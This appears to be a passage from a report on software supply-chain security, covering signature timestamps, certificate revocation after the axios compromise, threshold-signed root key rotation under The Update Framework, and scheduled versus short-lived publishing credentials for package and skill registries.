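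The timestamp is especially important in that example because the advisory's command accepts a signature from any workflow in Aqua's GitHub organisation. The project's real release workflow produced the malicious 0.69.4, and the advisory lists a signature for it. The command would probably have accepted that signature too, so the date is the only way to tell the two versions apart.

Keyless signing puts a timestamp on every signature. If an attacker controls the author's GitHub account from day 1 to day 5, only signatures from those days are in doubt, and the author can publish the dates so that installers reject those signatures.

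Revoking a key without regard to dates can be disruptive. On 31 March 2026, the workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of axios, a common JavaScript library. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not get the signing certificate, but OpenAI replaced it anyway and immediately stopped new notarizations with the old one. Notarization is Apple's check on new software, and Macs block downloaded apps that lack it unless the user overrides the warning.

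OpenAI waited until 8 May to revoke the certificate because revocation would also block new downloads and first launches of its genuine older apps. The delay was reasonable because a forger would still have needed Apple's notarization. Skill authors have no such second check, so a delay would be much more dangerous for them. A registry could add that check by refusing new releases signed with the old key, while installers continued to accept earlier releases that were timestamped.

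### Replacing a root key that users already trust

An installer can accept a new signing key if it was signed with a key the installer already trusts. There is no key above a root key, so the old root key has to sign the new one. This fails if there is only one root key and someone steals it, because the thief can also sign a replacement, and users can't tell which replacement came from the owner.

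An author working alone can prepare for a key theft by creating a backup key, keeping it offline and publishing its digest with the first release. After a theft, the author announces the new key in a message signed with the backup key. This works only if installers recorded the digest before the theft and use it to verify the backup key.

A registry can instead divide control among several keyholders. Suppose version 4 of a registry's root file lists keys A, B, C, D and E, and any three of them can sign. Someone steals E, so the keyholders write version 5, which replaces E with F. Under the rules of The Update Framework, installers accept version 5 only if it has:

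- valid signatures from three of the keys in version 4
- valid signatures from three of the keys in version 5

A, B and C are on both lists, so their three signatures meet both conditions. Requiring signatures from the old keys proves that the previous group approved the change. Requiring signatures from the new keys shows that the new keyholders can sign, which matters more when most of the group changes. Without that check, a mistake in the new list could lock everyone out of future updates.

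If a change requires signatures from t of n keyholders, an attacker has to steal t keys to make one, and the group can lose n − t keys and still make changes. With three of five, the registry can survive two thefts or two losses. Requiring all five would make theft harder, but losing a single key would then prevent any replacement.

A laptop that was last online when version 2 was current has to fetch versions 3, 4 and 5 and check each against the one before it. The registry must therefore keep every old root file. If an attacker gets three keys, they can make a valid version 5 of their own, so this method no longer helps and the registry would have to distribute a new installer with a new root through some other trusted channel.

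Users can also reduce the disruption by trusting an identifier that stays the same when a certificate is replaced. After OpenAI replaced its certificate, it told companies that allow only approved apps on their Macs to update their settings if they had approved the certificate's fingerprint. Companies that had approved OpenAI's Apple team number might not need to change anything, since that number stayed the same. But they rely on Apple to issue certificates for that number only to OpenAI.

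### Scheduled rotation or short-lived credentials

Many organisations replace their tokens on a schedule. If they replace a token every 90 days and it leaks unnoticed at a random time, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. That is too slow to stop most of the attacks described here. The attacker in the invoice-reader example published two days after stealing the token, and a 90-day schedule would have had a 2/90 chance, or about 2%, of replacing it in that time.

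Frequent rotation helps more but can interrupt the project's own work. Proulx inferred that Trivy had replaced its token because six scheduled jobs in a row failed before the new token reached them. But a team that replaces its npm token every few months gets practice, so it is less likely to delete the wrong one in an emergency.

Short-lived credentials avoid most of this work, and Cline switched to them for npm after its incident. Projects must still revoke the old token, as the Ultralytics attack showed in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that the axios attacker took over the main maintainer's npm account and published with a long-lived token, bypassing the project's trusted publishing workflow.

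With no stored token to steal, attackers have more reason to target the account or the workflow, as the TanStack attacker did. That attacker never changed the workflow's file, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), so inspecting the file would not have revealed the attack. The weakness, according to TanStack's account quoted by AppSec Santa (2026), is that once an owner has set up the link, nobody reviews individual releases, and any code in the workflow can obtain a credential to publish.

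The same weakness affects credentials for other services. *Reminder* (2026), from the automated-build company CircleCI, describes a customer whose build ran the malicious Trivy, which copied a temporary credential for Amazon's cloud service. Someone used that credential to get into the customer's account.

Short-lived credentials are still better for publishing, as long as a person approves each release outside the workflow. Scheduled rotation remains useful for secrets that cannot be short-lived, such as the token ClawHub still requires for automated skill releases.
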